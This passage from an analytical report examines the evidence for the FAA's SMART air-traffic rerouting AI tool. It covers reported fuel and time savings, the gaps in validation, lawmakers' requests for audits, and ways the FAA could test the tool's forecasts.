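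The FAA has published a few results. Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* reports that the Washington stage helped reroute about 180 flights and saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is about 30 hours of flying time, from fewer than four flights a day over the 50 days. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* gives the FAA's example of a flight from Tampa to Dallas on which the tool saved 42 minutes, though that flight was clearly not typical.

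These figures suggest that some of the recommendations were useful. They do not measure how often SMART predicted congestion correctly, how many suggestions staff rejected, or how the tool performs when a data stream fails. The calculated savings also depend on an estimate of how long each flight would have taken on its original route.

If SMART predicts congestion and planners reroute flights, nobody can see whether the congestion would have occurred. Collision alerts have the same problem. But SMART is not used to keep aircraft a safe distance apart, so the FAA could safely withhold a random sample of its recommendations and compare outcomes with and without them. An air traffic agent's developers could not safely withhold conflict warnings.

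Members of Congress have asked for much of the missing evidence. In an October letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they asked the FAA to pause SMART. They also asked how it performed in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages, whether the FAA tracked rejected recommendations, and what results would make the 90-day evaluation a success.

The letter also cited a federal policy memo that classes AI in traffic control systems as high-impact. Such systems need testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and operator training. The lawmakers asked whether the Department of Transportation considered SMART high-impact and, if not, why.

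The controllers' union, NATCA, said it had not been involved in SMART's design, testing or implementation and could not judge the tool's effect on its members, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. The October letter said that some front-line safety staff had heard about the launch only days before, or not at all. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that a separate group of House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to audit the tool's risk assessments and performance standards.

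Davis reports that, according to officials, SMART went through phased operational testing, staff training and assessments before the national expansion. But two dozen House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had received no substantive information proving that it had been properly validated. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that the FAA declined to comment to the press and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly. The lawmakers also mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, but a telecommunications problem caused it, so it is not evidence about how well SMART works.

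At the December hearing, a congressman asked Bedford which benchmarks would show that the tool was ready to expand. Bedford named none, but said that a safety officer was part of the project and that SMART was separate from controllers' systems, according to MeriTalk. That separation limits the harm a bad recommendation can do, but doesn't show that the recommendations are good.

Bedford also described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather information showed and forced 19 flights to divert from Washington. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find other routes. The FAA could test this by replaying the data available before the storm and checking whether SMART would have recommended those routes in time. It could repeat the test on days when a forecast storm never arrived, to see how often SMART would have recommended unnecessary reroutes.
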